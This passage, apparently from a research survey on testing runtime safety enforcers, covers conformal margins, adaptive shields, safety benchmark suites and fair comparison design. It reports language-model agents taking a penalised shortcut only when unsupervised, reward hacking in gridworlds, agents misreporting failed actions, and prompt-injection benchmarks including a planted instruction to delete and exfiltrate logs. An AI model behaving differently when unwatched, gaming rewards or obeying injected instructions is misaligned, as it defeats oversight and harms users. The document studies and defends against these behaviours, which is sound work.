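Conformal prediction computes the margin from past errors. Suppose a glucose predictor's last 19 overestimates were 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5 mg/dL, and that the next one should exceed the margin at most 10% of the time. Sort the n past errors and take the kth smallest as the margin, where

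k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

Here δ is the permitted failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. This gives k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18 and a margin of 9.0 mg/dL, so an action passes only if predicted glucose stays at or above 79 mg/dL.

This works because the next error exceeds the margin only when it ranks in the top two among the 19 old errors and itself. If it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, the probability of this is 2/20, or 10%.

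The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. A shift breaks this assumption. If a new patient's errors are twice as large, about half of them will exceed the margin, since 10 of the 19 old errors would do so after doubling. Kwon and colleagues note that exchangeability generally fails in control tasks even without a shift, because the controller's actions change which states occur.

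They therefore use adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 and which adjusts the margin while the system runs. In its basic form, a working value δₜ replaces the fixed δ in the formula for k, with an update after every step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + η(δ − eₜ)

The value eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. Each miss lowers δₜ and so widens the margin. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

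(1/T) Σₜ eₜ = δ + (δ₁ − δ_T₊₁) / (ηT)

The left side is the share of misses. The working value can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the margin becomes infinite, so misses stop and the value rises again. If it goes above 1, every step counts as a miss, so the value falls. The last term therefore shrinks as T grows, regardless of the errors or how they shift. With δ = 0.02, η = 0.05 and a starting value of δ₁ = 0.02, the share of misses is guaranteed to be within about 2 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps, but only within about 21 points after 100 steps.

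After a shift, therefore, only a guarantee about the long-run average still holds. It doesn't cover any particular step or the period just after the change, so the permitted misses could all come while a robot is passing an obstacle.

### Adaptive shielding under hidden parameters

The adaptive shield of Kwon and colleagues combines this kind of margin with a way to infer the environment's dynamics during an episode. They first trained a few neural networks, called basis functions, on 1,000 episodes with varying physics. The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of their outputs:

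ŝₜ₊₁ = b₁g₁(sₜ, aₜ) + … + bₖgₖ(sₜ, aₜ)

In a new episode, the networks g₁ to gₖ stay fixed and only the weights b₁ to bₖ change. The method fits the weights to the movements observed so far by least squares, which requires no retraining. The controller receives the weights as an extra input that describes the current physics. Unlike the belief described earlier, the weights can take values that never came up in training. But the networks have learned only from the training range, so their predictions outside it may still be wrong.

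During the first 100 steps of each episode, the method collects prediction errors without yet applying the conformal margin. These errors are relevant to the rest of the episode because the physics stays fixed. They would no longer be relevant if friction changed at step 500, so a test that changed the physics within an episode would be harder for this method.

After that, at each step, the shield lets the controller's action through unchecked if the robot can't reach any obstacle in one step. Otherwise, it samples several actions from the controller, predicts the result of each and subtracts twice the conformal margin from the predicted clearance. It doubles the margin because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle can both be wrong. It then picks at random from the safest of the actions that pass, or takes the least bad one if none does.

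Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run violation rate is at most δ + ε(1 − δ), where ε is the share of steps with no safe action available. With δ = 2% and ε = 10%, this limit is 11.8%. The proof assumes that the prediction error stays within the margin with probability 1 − δ at every step. Adaptive conformal prediction doesn't ensure this under a shift, but its long-run average guarantee gives a limit that is only slightly looser. A violation requires either an error larger than the margin or a step without a safe action, so the long-run rate can't exceed δ + ε as long as the margin keeps adapting.

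Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing an object and driving in circles. The competing algorithms received the true physical parameters, while the shielded controller had to infer them. Outside the training range, the full method, which also rewards the controller for safe choices during training, performed well with few violations in all four tasks. CPO had few violations but performed poorly, while PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag performed well but had many violations. The results are reported as scatter plots, so the exact differences are hard to state.

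The extra obstacles mentioned earlier complicate the out-of-range results for three of the four tasks. The fourth, the circle task, kept its layout, and the HalfCheetah test had no obstacles because its hazard was exceeding a speed limit. The method also did well in both of these tests, which makes it more likely that it can cope with unfamiliar physics.

The shield's full check ran at 6% to 23% of steps, depending on the robot and task, and increased computing time per episode by at most 14%. Whenever the check runs, the shield chooses among new samples and can replace an action that was already safe, so the trigger rate doesn't measure how often the shield blocks unsafe actions. In the diabetes testbed, the predictive shield triggered at 17% to 34% of decisions. Running with it took 33 to 41 times as long as running without a shield, because it predicts 24 steps ahead for many candidate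 actions. That may still be fast enough, since decisions are five minutes apart.

Results within the training range are more mixed. Kwon and colleagues tested the full method with PPO-Lag on eight robot-task pairs, letting the shield sample 5, 10, 20 or 50 actions. The violation rate was lower than with PPO-Lag alone in 24 of the 32 cases. With RCPO as the base, it was lower in 19 of 32. Violations fell most clearly in the simpler robot's circle task with PPO-Lag, from 13.4% of steps to between 2.0% and 4.3%. When the car had to reach a goal, the rate was 3.4% without the method and 3.4% to 3.8% with it, above the 2% failure probability set in the first version of the paper.

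Sampling more actions didn't consistently help, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to prediction errors. Choosing the action that looks best out of 50 may even favour actions whose danger the predictor underestimates.

An experimenter can test whether inferring the hidden parameter limits accuracy by giving the true value to an otherwise similar system. Kwon and colleagues gave it to two other predictors, and outside the training range both were about as accurate as the one that had to infer it, so better inference alone probably would not have removed the remaining errors.

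## Choosing an existing environment or building a new one

It makes sense to look first at published environments, because a new one takes work to build and has no earlier results to compare with. Four of the five points to check come from the first section: known ground truth, a hazard that the experimenter can hide, conditions that can vary one at a time, and a place to insert any enforcer. The fifth is how much time and compute an episode takes, since measuring rare violations requires many episodes.

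### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced nine small puzzles that are a natural place to start. In each, the agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of at most 10 × 10 cells for at most 100 steps. Each step normally subtracts one point, and in several puzzles reaching the goal adds 50.

Each puzzle has two scores. The agent receives the reward but can't see the performance function, which measures what the designers want. In one puzzle, a box blocks the way to the goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* reports that pushing the box sideways earns 43 on both scores. Pushing it into a corner, where the agent can't get it out again, earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35.

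A hidden score gives the experimenter a ready-made record of harm, but it doesn't make the hazard itself hidden. The box and the corner are in plain view, so an enforcer fails here only if its designer didn't think of the rule. Hidden state clearly matters in two of the nine puzzles. In one, a simulated friend or foe predicts which of two boxes the agent will choose and places the reward accordingly. In the other, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can step into a bucket that makes every dry plant look watered. An enforcer that relies on the same observation would also mistake the dry plants for watered ones.

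The lava puzzle tests distribution shift. The agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and in the test the bridge has moved up or down by one cell. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) explain in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* that the lava then blocks the path that was best in training. Two learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points in the test. These results are dated, and the scores don't separate harm from failure to reach the goal. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, which loses 100 points without any violation.

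The published lava puzzle is of little use for comparing enforcers because the lava is visible. An enforcer with the rule "never step onto lava" prevents every violation in both layouts, and only an enforcer that relies on a stored map of the training layout can fail. Limiting the enforcer's view to the neighbouring cells wouldn't change this, since the rule depends only on those cells. To make the puzzle useful, the designer would have to hide the lava completely and provide an unreliable cue instead, such as a heat reading that is right 80% of the time. With at most 100 cells and three bridge positions, the puzzle would still have at most 300 states, few enough to compute the true risks exactly.

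### Language models in the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned all nine puzzles into text in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. Their prompt contained the grid, the agent's identity and the possible moves, but not the goal, the rewards or the dangers. They first tested four models without any training on the puzzles: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before it answers. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

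The clearest result comes from a puzzle about supervision. A shortcut to the goal crosses a tile with a 30-point penalty. The agent's reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes it. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see when. An agent that crosses the tile once in every episode should therefore have a hidden score 15 points below its reward on average. GPT-5-mini had a reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4, a gap of 14.7, so it probably took the shortcut in nearly every unsupervised episode.

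An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. In another puzzle, a tile on the path to the goal shuts the agent down half the time, and the designers want the agent to accept this risk instead of pressing a button that disables the tile. The reasoning version of Qwen3 had the best hidden score, 41.3, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect.

In the lava puzzle, the four models averaged between −54.7 and −6.5 points, out of a best possible score of about 40. These scores aren't comparable with those from 2017 because the episodes were half as long, which halves the penalty for wandering. Newer models have overtaken all four, so the scores don't show how today's strongest agents would do.

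Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train four smaller models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on four of the puzzles. Before training, the models did badly on all four and showed no comparable gap between reward and hidden score. After training on the supervision puzzle, two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although its training had not fully converged. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower for the larger model, but in these rounded figures it is 15 points for both.

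The larger model's reward also suggests that it had learned to avoid the tile when supervised and to cross it otherwise, which is the behaviour that Leike and colleagues designed the puzzle to detect. On average, an agent that crossed the tile whether or not it was supervised would lose 15 points, so it couldn't earn more than 35.

Results on the other three puzzles varied. In a boat race that rewards the agent for crossing arrow tiles, the trained models moved back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. In the island puzzle, the smaller models learned to walk into the water, because a short episode loses fewer points than a long, aimless one. In one run, the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal. In the lava puzzle, training worked for models of every size, though Leike and colleagues point out that this puzzle no longer tests distribution shift if the agent trains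 on many variants of the lava lake.

Çağatan and Zhao tried four remedies for the unsafe behaviour: giving credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a history of ten steps instead of two, and a bonus for varied output. None of them fixed it. The exploration prompts only delayed the behaviour, and a large bonus made the output incoherent.

None of these remedies is a runtime enforcer, so the study compares only models and training methods. But it supplies controllers that reliably break a rule, which are needed for testing an enforcer. In the supervision puzzle, an enforcer could block the shortcut, and the experimenter could measure whether the model finds the longer route or keeps trying the blocked tile.

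### Robotics suites

Most robotics suites share an interface called Gym, in which the controller passes its action to a "step" function and gets back an observation and a reward. An experimenter can add any enforcer by having it change the action just before that call. The suites differ more in which hazards an experimenter can hide and which distributions they can shift.

In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019), a simulated robot drives to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile objects and moving obstacles. The suite returns a separate cost for each kind of danger at every step and rearranges the layout for every episode.

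An experimenter can hide hazards in Safety Gym by changing one setting, because the robot detects each kind of object with a separate distance sensor and the one for dangerous areas can be turned off. But these areas are only circles on the floor with no physical effect, so without the sensor, nothing the robot observes would reveal them. Adding noise to the sensor would work better.

The rankings in the suite's original results can change under other conditions. Ray and colleagues measured how far each algorithm exceeded the cost limit, on a scale where 1 is the excess of a learner that ignores safety. Over 18 environments, CPO averaged 0.593 and PPO-Lagrangian 0.026. The order was reversed in Kwon and colleagues' tests under unfamiliar physics, described earlier.

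Safety Gym is out of date. SourcePulse's software directory entry, *safety-gym*, lists it as an archive, and it depends on a library that has had no updates or support since 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed this dependency, expanded the suite to 54 environments and added tasks where the robot has only a camera. They estimate that a custom environment takes about 100 lines of code. New experiments should start with Safety-Gymnasium. Kwon and colleagues' hidden-parameter tests used the same kinds of tasks, so adding hidden physics is feasible.

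*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is the only one of these suites that comes with a set of enforcers, including a predictive filter, a barrier-function filter and a learned safety layer that corrects actions. It simulates a pole balanced on a cart and two simplified drones. Designers can give an enforcer the equations of motion in symbolic form. An experimenter can vary masses and lengths, add wind, and disturb the actions or the observations, each separately and repeatably.

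The simplest drone moves only up and down, and shows how little a hidden hazard requires. Its upward acceleration is

a = T / m − g

where T is the thrust, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the true mass is 30% higher than the enforcer assumes. A thrust that should hold the drone level then lets it accelerate downwards at 0.23 g, or 2.3 m/s², and it drops a metre in less than a second. One exact reading of the acceleration would reveal the mass, so the experimenter has to add noise to keep it hidden for longer. Since height and speed fully describe this drone's state, the experimenter can also compute the exact safety margin V, described earlier for reachability filters, on a grid.

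The published comparison is between complete control systems. For example, Yuan and colleagues compare a predictive controller that learns from data with a PPO controller that has a safety layer. This doesn't show which enforcer would do better with the same controller, but the suite can be used to test this. The suite runs 10 to 20 times faster than real time.

*GUARD* (2023) lets users customise robots, tasks and constraints, and includes a wide range of safe-learning algorithms. Most of its tasks involve locomotion. Its published experiments compare learning algorithms, so anyone using it to compare enforcers should first check that they can change the physics and sensors as well as the tasks.

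*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) has six tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom. The agent has only a first-person view, so much of the scene is out of sight. In one task, the agent collects weapons, and carrying too many slows it down and counts as a violation. This danger builds up through earlier choices, like the heat in the Thermal Unicycle, but a status bar displays the agent's weapons.

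The engine also provides the true label and distance of everything in the image. When Tomilin and colleagues gave a learner the distances in a cave-descent task, its reward rose by 34%. An experimenter could use the same data to compare an enforcer that has the distances with one that has only the image, much as Kim and colleagues did with infrared.

The suite's three difficulty levels could serve as a distribution shift, but moving up a level can change several things at once. In a shooting task, for example, the targets become both fewer and faster. A major advantage of the suite is its simulation speed of up to 50,000 steps per second, or about 24 full-length episodes of 2,100 steps each. The published experiments compare six training methods but no runtime enforcers.

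### Benchmarks for software agents

Some benchmarks for software agents consist of recordings, so they can't show what would happen after an enforcer blocked an action. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 such recordings, averaging 24 steps, in which nobody attacks the agent. The risky ones contain the agent's own mistakes, such as sending a transfer without confirming the recipient, or reporting that an email was sent after the email tool returned an error.

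Language models judge the complete records fairly well. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average F1 score of 80.3 out of 100 for distinguishing safe from risky records, compared with 91.0 for trained people. But an enforcer has to decide before the record is complete. To approximate this, Wang and colleagues cut risky records off after the first risky action and mixed 400 of these with 400 harmless partial records. GPT-5.5 did best on this set, with a score of only 64.4. Its reported scores imply that it caught 180 of the risky records (45%) and wrongly flagged 52 of the harmless ones (13%).

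HINTBench can compare detectors, but not fallbacks or an agent's reaction to a block. Wang and colleagues say it doesn't test whether a system can block a danger or recover from it.

*EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo et al., 2026) contains 450 tasks that an agent actually carries out. The user's request is harmless, but a file, web page or other resource contains an attacker's instructions. Each task runs in an isolated Windows environment that resets between runs. To determine whether harm occurred, the researchers check both the agent's record and the operating system's log of processes and network connections, so their judgments are close to ground truth.

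Kuang and colleagues compared nine combinations of three models and three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. The most vulnerable combination was DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the Codex harness, where 68.4% of attacks succeeded. They refined the attacks using feedback from one fixed combination, so a lower rate on another combination may partly mean that the attacks fit it less well. They planned to release the tasks only after safety checks, so an experimenter should confirm that the tasks are available.

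*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan et al., 2026) ran 128 similar cases on 14 combinations of model and harness. Attack success ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%, and changing the harness could reverse which of two models was more vulnerable. With the OpenClaw harness, attacks succeeded in 54.7% of runs against GLM-5.2 and 31.2% against MiniMax M3. With Nanobot, they succeeded in 12.6% of runs against GLM-5.2 and 26.8% against MiniMax M3. A comparison of enforcers therefore has to keep the harness fixed.

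Bai and colleagues' results also show that detecting a danger isn't enough to prevent it. With OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, yet attacks succeeded in 54.7%. In at least 46.9% of runs, the model identified a risk and an attack still succeeded. These figures depend on outcome labels from another language model, GPT-5.4.

EvoRiskBench and HarnessRisk compare unmodified models and harnesses. Switching harnesses changes the permission checks, which are a kind of enforcement, but it also changes the tools and the memory. To compare enforcers, an experimenter would keep the model and the harness fixed and insert each enforcer in front of the tool calls. Removing the attacker's text from a task would give a harmless version for measuring false interventions. Hiding the hazard is harder because an enforcer that can read everything the agent reads can also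 read the attack, so the experimenter would have to decide which parts of the record to withhold from the enforcer.

### How they compare

Published comparison tables need checking against the original papers. For example, Tomilin and colleagues list Safety Gym as fully observed, although its users can choose which sensors the robot has.

| Environment | Ground truth | Hiding the hazard | Varying the conditions | Inserting an enforcer | Cost of an episode |
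|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | Exact | Needs new code in most puzzles | One change of layout, in the lava puzzle | Possible before each move | Up to 100 simple steps, or as many model calls |
| Safety Gym | Costs at every step | Remove a sensor or add noise | Random layouts; new physics needs code | Possible before each step | Physics simulation on outdated software |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Costs at every step | Camera-only tasks or custom code | Custom environments | Possible before each step | Physics simulation |
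| safe-control-gym | Equations of motion | Withhold a mass or length and add noise | Masses, lengths, wind and noise, each separately | Filters included | 10 to 20 times faster than real time |
| HASARD | Costs, object labels and distances | First-person view only | Three levels, often with several changes | Possible, with new code | Up to 24 episodes per second |
| HINTBench | Labels checked by people | Withhold part of the record | Fixed records | Detectors only | Model calls on a finished record |
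| EvoRiskBench | System logs | Withhold part of the record | Nine routes of attack and five kinds of harm | Possible before tool calls | A full agent run |
| HarnessRisk | Labels from a language model | Withhold part of the record | Six phases of an agent's operation | Possible before tool calls | A full agent run with three user messages |

For physical control, only safe-control-gym covers all five points with little or no new code. None of the benchmarks for software agents does. Baheri and Wei's file-system sandbox comes closer, but it is much simpler than a real workspace. The diabetes testbed already compares shields, though only for one kind of task.

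### When to adapt a suite and when to build one

The choice depends mostly on where the hidden variable comes from. An experimenter can work through it in this order:

1. Write down the hidden variable and the shift in one sentence each, such as "the enforcer doesn't know the drone's mass" and "the drone is heavier in the test than in the data". If this isn't possible, it is too early to choose an environment.
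2. Look for a suite that already simulates the variable. If there is one, remove the sensor that reveals it, or add noise. Before investing more time, install the suite and reproduce one published result, since old code may no longer run.
3. If no suite simulates the variable, check whether it depends only on things that a suite already reports. If so, add it in a wrapper, a layer of code around the "step" function. For example, a wrapper for Safety-Gymnasium could add the hidden heat counter described earlier, using the suite's dangerous areas as the hot cells. The robot's physics would stay the same.
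4. Write a new environment if the variable has to affect images or tool responses in ways that the suite can't produce, if the suite consists only of recordings, or if the experiment needs exact risks and the suite has too many states. For software agents, building matched histories like those in LatentRiskBench into a small set of working tools may be easier than adapting a large benchmark.
5. Run a pilot with no enforcer and with one that has the ground truth. If the two have similar results, the environment can't rank the enforcers in between.

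*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) shows why the pilot is worth running. In one family of gridworlds, learners with and without a shield had almost the same rewards and numbers of violations, regardless of grid size. The pits may have been so far from the best paths that the learners found safe routes without a shield. Moving the hazard closer to the best route, or using a greedier controller, would give the enforcers more unsafe actions to prevent.

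Other researchers also need to know what the experimenter changed. The documentation should give the versions of the suite and simulator and every setting that differs from the original. It should also state what the enforcer does and doesn't receive, and the range of the hidden variable in both the building data and the test. It should include episode length, which was halved in the language-model gridworlds, and how the environment encodes actions. Ray and colleagues warn that this encoding can affect methods that replace an action with the closest safe one.

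Finally, the documentation should list any runs the experimenter left out. Leike and colleagues discarded the worst quarter of their training runs because one of the algorithms was unstable. In a comparison of enforcers, those runs could contain most of the violations, so the comparison should include them.

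## Setting up a fair comparison

An enforcer can come out ahead because it had more data, a better fallback or an easier controller to supervise. To rule out such explanations, the experimenter should make these choices in order, before running any enforcer:

1. Fix the safety property.
2. Give every enforcer the same data, observations and tuning budget.
3. Fix the fallback.
4. Choose the controllers.
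5. Add reference enforcers that mark the ends of the scale.
6. Choose the test shifts and keep them out of tuning.

The experiments of Baheri and Wei illustrate most of these steps.

### Fix the safety property

A safety property defines which states are unsafe, for how many steps the system must avoid them, and what probability of failure is acceptable. In the 7 × 7 grid of Baheri and Wei, the agent must get from one corner to the opposite corner without entering the unsafe block in the middle. An episode lasts 16 steps, and the risk limit is 0.10. Without a shield, the worst possible controller enters the unsafe block in almost every episode.

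The shield doesn't know how often moves slip, so it estimates this from logs. For each state and action, it uses the first n₀ recorded outcomes. Baheri and Wei fix n₀ before looking at the logs, because the number of times an agent returns to a state can depend on what happened there earlier. The shield then allows for every set of probabilities whose distance from the observed frequencies (the sum of the absolute differences) is at most

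β = √( (2 / n₀) · ln( (2ᵐ − 2) · R / δ ) )

Here m is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of state-action pairs with an uncertain outcome, and δ is the permitted chance that the true probabilities lie outside the range for at least one pair. With m = 2, R = 96, δ = 0.05 and n₀ = 4,000, β is 0.064. If the logs contain at least n₀ outcomes for an action and none is harmful, the shield assumes that the action could cause harm up to 3.2% of the time (β/2). If they contain fewer than n₀ outcomes, it assumes that the action could always cause harm.

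The certified risk comes from the recursion in the first section, using the most dangerous of these probabilities instead of the true ones. A program starts by permitting every action, then forbids one at a time until the certified risk is within the limit. It gives priority to forbidding moves that the task doesn't need, so it closes off the unsafe block and leaves a route to the goal.

When Baheri and Wei repeated this on fresh datasets, the average true risk was 0.002 with 2,500 logged episodes and 0.008 with 12,000. Risk rose because more data reduced the shields' uncertainty, so they permitted more actions. Both risks were far below the limit of 0.10, but comparing only the true risks would have favored the shields with less data.

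The property also has to define what counts as a step. In Baheri and Wei's second environment, only executed tool calls count towards the limit of ten. If blocked proposals counted too, an enforcer that blocked often would use up the episode and leave the controller fewer chances to do harm.

### Give every enforcer the same data, observations and tuning budget

The second environment is a simulated file system. The agent has to get a confirmation before making an authorised change in a protected production directory. Each time it reads a file, it has a 50% chance of obtaining the confirmation. Calls misfire 12% of the time. The shield tracks whether the agent is in the protected directory, can write, has confirmation, and has issued a destructive call.

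The agent can cause harm in two ways. It can use "chmod" to give itself write access to production before confirmation and then write or delete, or it can delete something elsewhere and then send data out. Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never does either, then built five shields from these logs. The table gives averages over 200 repetitions.

| Shield | How it uses the logs | Certified risk | Harm with an adversarial controller | Success with a competent controller | State-action pairs forbidden |
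|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count threshold | Forbids pairs logged fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 99% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian | Combines the logs with prior probabilities | 0 | 0% | 99% | 8.3% |
| Plug-in | Treats the logged frequencies as exact | 0 | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Policy-specific | Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0, for that agent | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Robust (Baheri and Wei) | Assumes the worst probabilities that fit the logs | 0 | 0% | 99% | 4.2% |

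Because all five shields used the same logs, the differences come from how they handle gaps in those logs. The logs contained no harm, so the plug-in shield set the risk to zero. The robust shield blocked an unlogged action if any of its possible results could lead to harm. To do this, it needs a list of what each call can return, which isn't in the logs. A fair comparison has to give that list to every enforcer that could use it.

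Every enforcer should also receive the same observations, unless the experiment is about sensors, as the hotplate experiment was. Otherwise, an enforcer could score higher because of a better camera rather than a better method.

Uneven tuning is a less visible source of unfairness. Researchers naturally spend more effort tuning their own method than the ones they compare it with. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares reinforcement-learning algorithms after trying up to 200 configurations of each. In continuous-control tasks, the ranking of the algorithms kept changing with the number of configurations tried, even after the best scores had begun to level off. The paper recommends trying 25 to 50 configurations as a practical compromise. Enforcers usually have fewer settings to tune than learning algorithms, so they may need fewer trials, but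 each enforcer should get the same number of trials, the same episodes and the same tuning goal.

### Fix the fallback

Baheri and Wei use three fallbacks, depending on the controller. The random and adversarial controllers choose only among permitted actions. If the scripted agent proposes a forbidden action, the episode ends with a safe halt. For language models, the shield blocks the call and prompts the model again, then halts the episode at the fourth consecutive blocked call. The certificate covers all three fallbacks because it depends only on which actions take effect, but task success also depends on the fallback.

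The language models were small Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They read the full transcript and chose one tool at a time, behind the shield built from the scripted agent's logs. In 39 of 150 episodes, the first file they read contained an attacker's instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The table shows five of the seven controllers tested.

| Controller | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Blocks per 100 executed calls |
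|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| 1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| 3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
| 7B, with more random choices | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 6.1 |

The 3B model succeeded more often with the shield because it went back for a skipped confirmation after a block. It could do this only because the shield prompted it again. If the shield had halted at the first forbidden call, it would have prevented just as much harm, but each of these episodes would have failed and the gain from 3.3% to 38.7% would have disappeared. Prompting again doesn't help every model, since the 1.5B model never recovered from its first block.

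The wording of the refusal can also matter. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared two refusal messages while enforcing the same rules in customer-service tasks. One said only that the call had not gone through, while the other named the broken rule and gave a hint. With the second message, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of denied actions that the agent later carried out correctly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

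Task success was 72.7% without a guard, 68.9% with the bare refusal and 70.9% with the hint. The drop with the bare refusal is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), while the smaller drop with the hint could be (p = 0.21). A researcher who tested only the bare refusal would conclude that the rules reduce task success. But the difference between the two replies could also be due to chance (p = 0.13).

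The largest model did worse with the hint, but the hint can't explain most of the drop. In 35 of the 43 tasks that the model solved only with the bare refusal, the run in the hint condition had no blocks, so the model never saw a hint. Sankar and colleagues ran each task once per condition, and the agents' random choices made the runs diverge. Running each task several times, with matching random seeds where possible, would reduce this noise.

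In *ToolSafe* (2026), the content of the reply also affected safety. A guard model checked the tool calls of an agent attacked through instructions hidden in tool outputs. When the agent received only the guard's safety rating, 26.0% of attacks succeeded. When it also received the guard's explanation, 7.0% did. With the explanation, the agent also completed more harmless tasks, 58.1% instead of 52.5%. In another comparison, aborting the task and sending feedback led to about the same attack success rate, but the agent completed 20.8% of tasks with aborting and 42.8% with feedback. The aborting version also had an extra input filter, which may explain part of the difference.

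How the benchmark scores violations can also affect how much a second attempt helps. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that a gate improved success on airline tasks where a forbidden change corrupts the final database and so already counts as failure. Blocking the change gives the agent a chance to try something else.

In robotics, *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three filters using the same controller and backup plan. A robot had to get down a narrow hallway while a faster obstacle repeatedly swept through it, and the backup plan was to hide in a side pocket. Model predictive shielding lets the robot continue only if it can move for one more time step and then still reach safety. Gatekeeper also checks whether a later retreat would work, up to ten seconds ahead. The third filter uses a barrier function based on the same backup plan.

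Gatekeeper left the controller's action unchanged on 87.5% of steps and reached the goal. Model predictive shielding left it unchanged on 55.3% of steps and the barrier filter on 28.8%, and neither reached the goal. Because the methods shared a backup, the difference comes from the rule for when to intervene. Kim, Menon and colleagues warn that a poor backup can hide the advantage of a better rule, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison with a second backup.

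A fallback can also account for most of a filter's benefit. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested a filter that uses an exact copy of the simulator to predict the result of a robot arm's next movement. If the movement is unsafe, the filter looks for a safer one among 15 other proposals from the controller. If all are unsafe, it tries lifting the arm as a fallback. On two sets of tasks, this filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 and 23.5 percentage points. Removing the lifts reduced these gains by 5.8 and 9.5 points, while keeping the lifts but removing the choice among proposals reduced them by only 0.8 and 3.5 points.

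The experimenter should therefore record the number of retries, the text of the refusal, and what happens when the retries run out. In *OSGuard*, for example, an agent that uses up its retries fails the task. An experimenter comparing ways of detecting danger should keep all of this fixed. One comparing fallbacks should instead keep the detector fixed, as Krasowski and colleagues did when they gave replacement, projection and masking the same verified set of safe states.

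### Choose several controllers

The five sandbox shields looked identical when tested with the competent controller, even though two of them forbade nothing and another forbade about 77 of the 96 state-action pairs. Tests with the adversarial controller showed that the two shields that forbade nothing were useless against these hazards. These tests couldn't show whether forbidding 77 pairs interfered with the task, because the adversarial controller did not attempt the task.

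Testing with the competent controller couldn't show this either, because that controller had produced the logs. It mostly repeated actions that were common in the logs, which are the ones the count threshold permits. If a competent controller had favored different actions, the count threshold would probably have blocked it much more often.

The language models tend to act differently, but Baheri and Wei tested them only with the robust shield. Since the plug-in and policy-specific shields forbade nothing, the results without a shield show roughly how much harm these two would have allowed. The experiment doesn't show how much useful work the count threshold and the Bayesian shield would have prevented.

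A comparison needs at least four controllers:

- the one that produced the enforcer's data
- a competent one that does the task differently
- a weak or greedy one that makes honest mistakes
- an adversarial one that looks for the most dangerous permitted actions

In a small environment, the experimenter can compute the adversarial controller exactly. At each state, it takes the permitted action that gives the maximum in the worst-case risk recursion. In the grid, this controller caused harm in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes, close to the exact worst case of 0.9%. The competent and random controllers had a harm rate of 0.000, so testing only those two would have missed the remaining risk.

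The experimenter must also decide whether to train the controllers with the enforcer in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that a controller unaware of a filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, so it trains the controller with the same filter that will later supervise it. This can improve performance, but each enforcer is then tested with a different controller. It is best to run one comparison with frozen controllers and another in which each enforcer's controller gets the same amount of training.

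### Include reference enforcers

Results are hard to interpret without knowing the best and worst possible ones, so it helps to include three simple references: running with no enforcement, blocking every action, and using an enforcer that can observe the hidden hazard.

A run without enforcement shows how much harm there is to prevent. Baheri and Wei's scripted agent causes no harm even without a shield, so its runs can show only whether a shield interferes with the agent.

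Blocking everything shows whether the tasks need any risky actions. A second experiment by Sankar and colleagues came close to this with a guard that let agents read data but not change it. Across seven kinds of application, the guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut success on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, the success rate of attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%, because these tasks rarely require changing anything. On tasks like these, a precise enforcer and one that blocks every change would score about the same.

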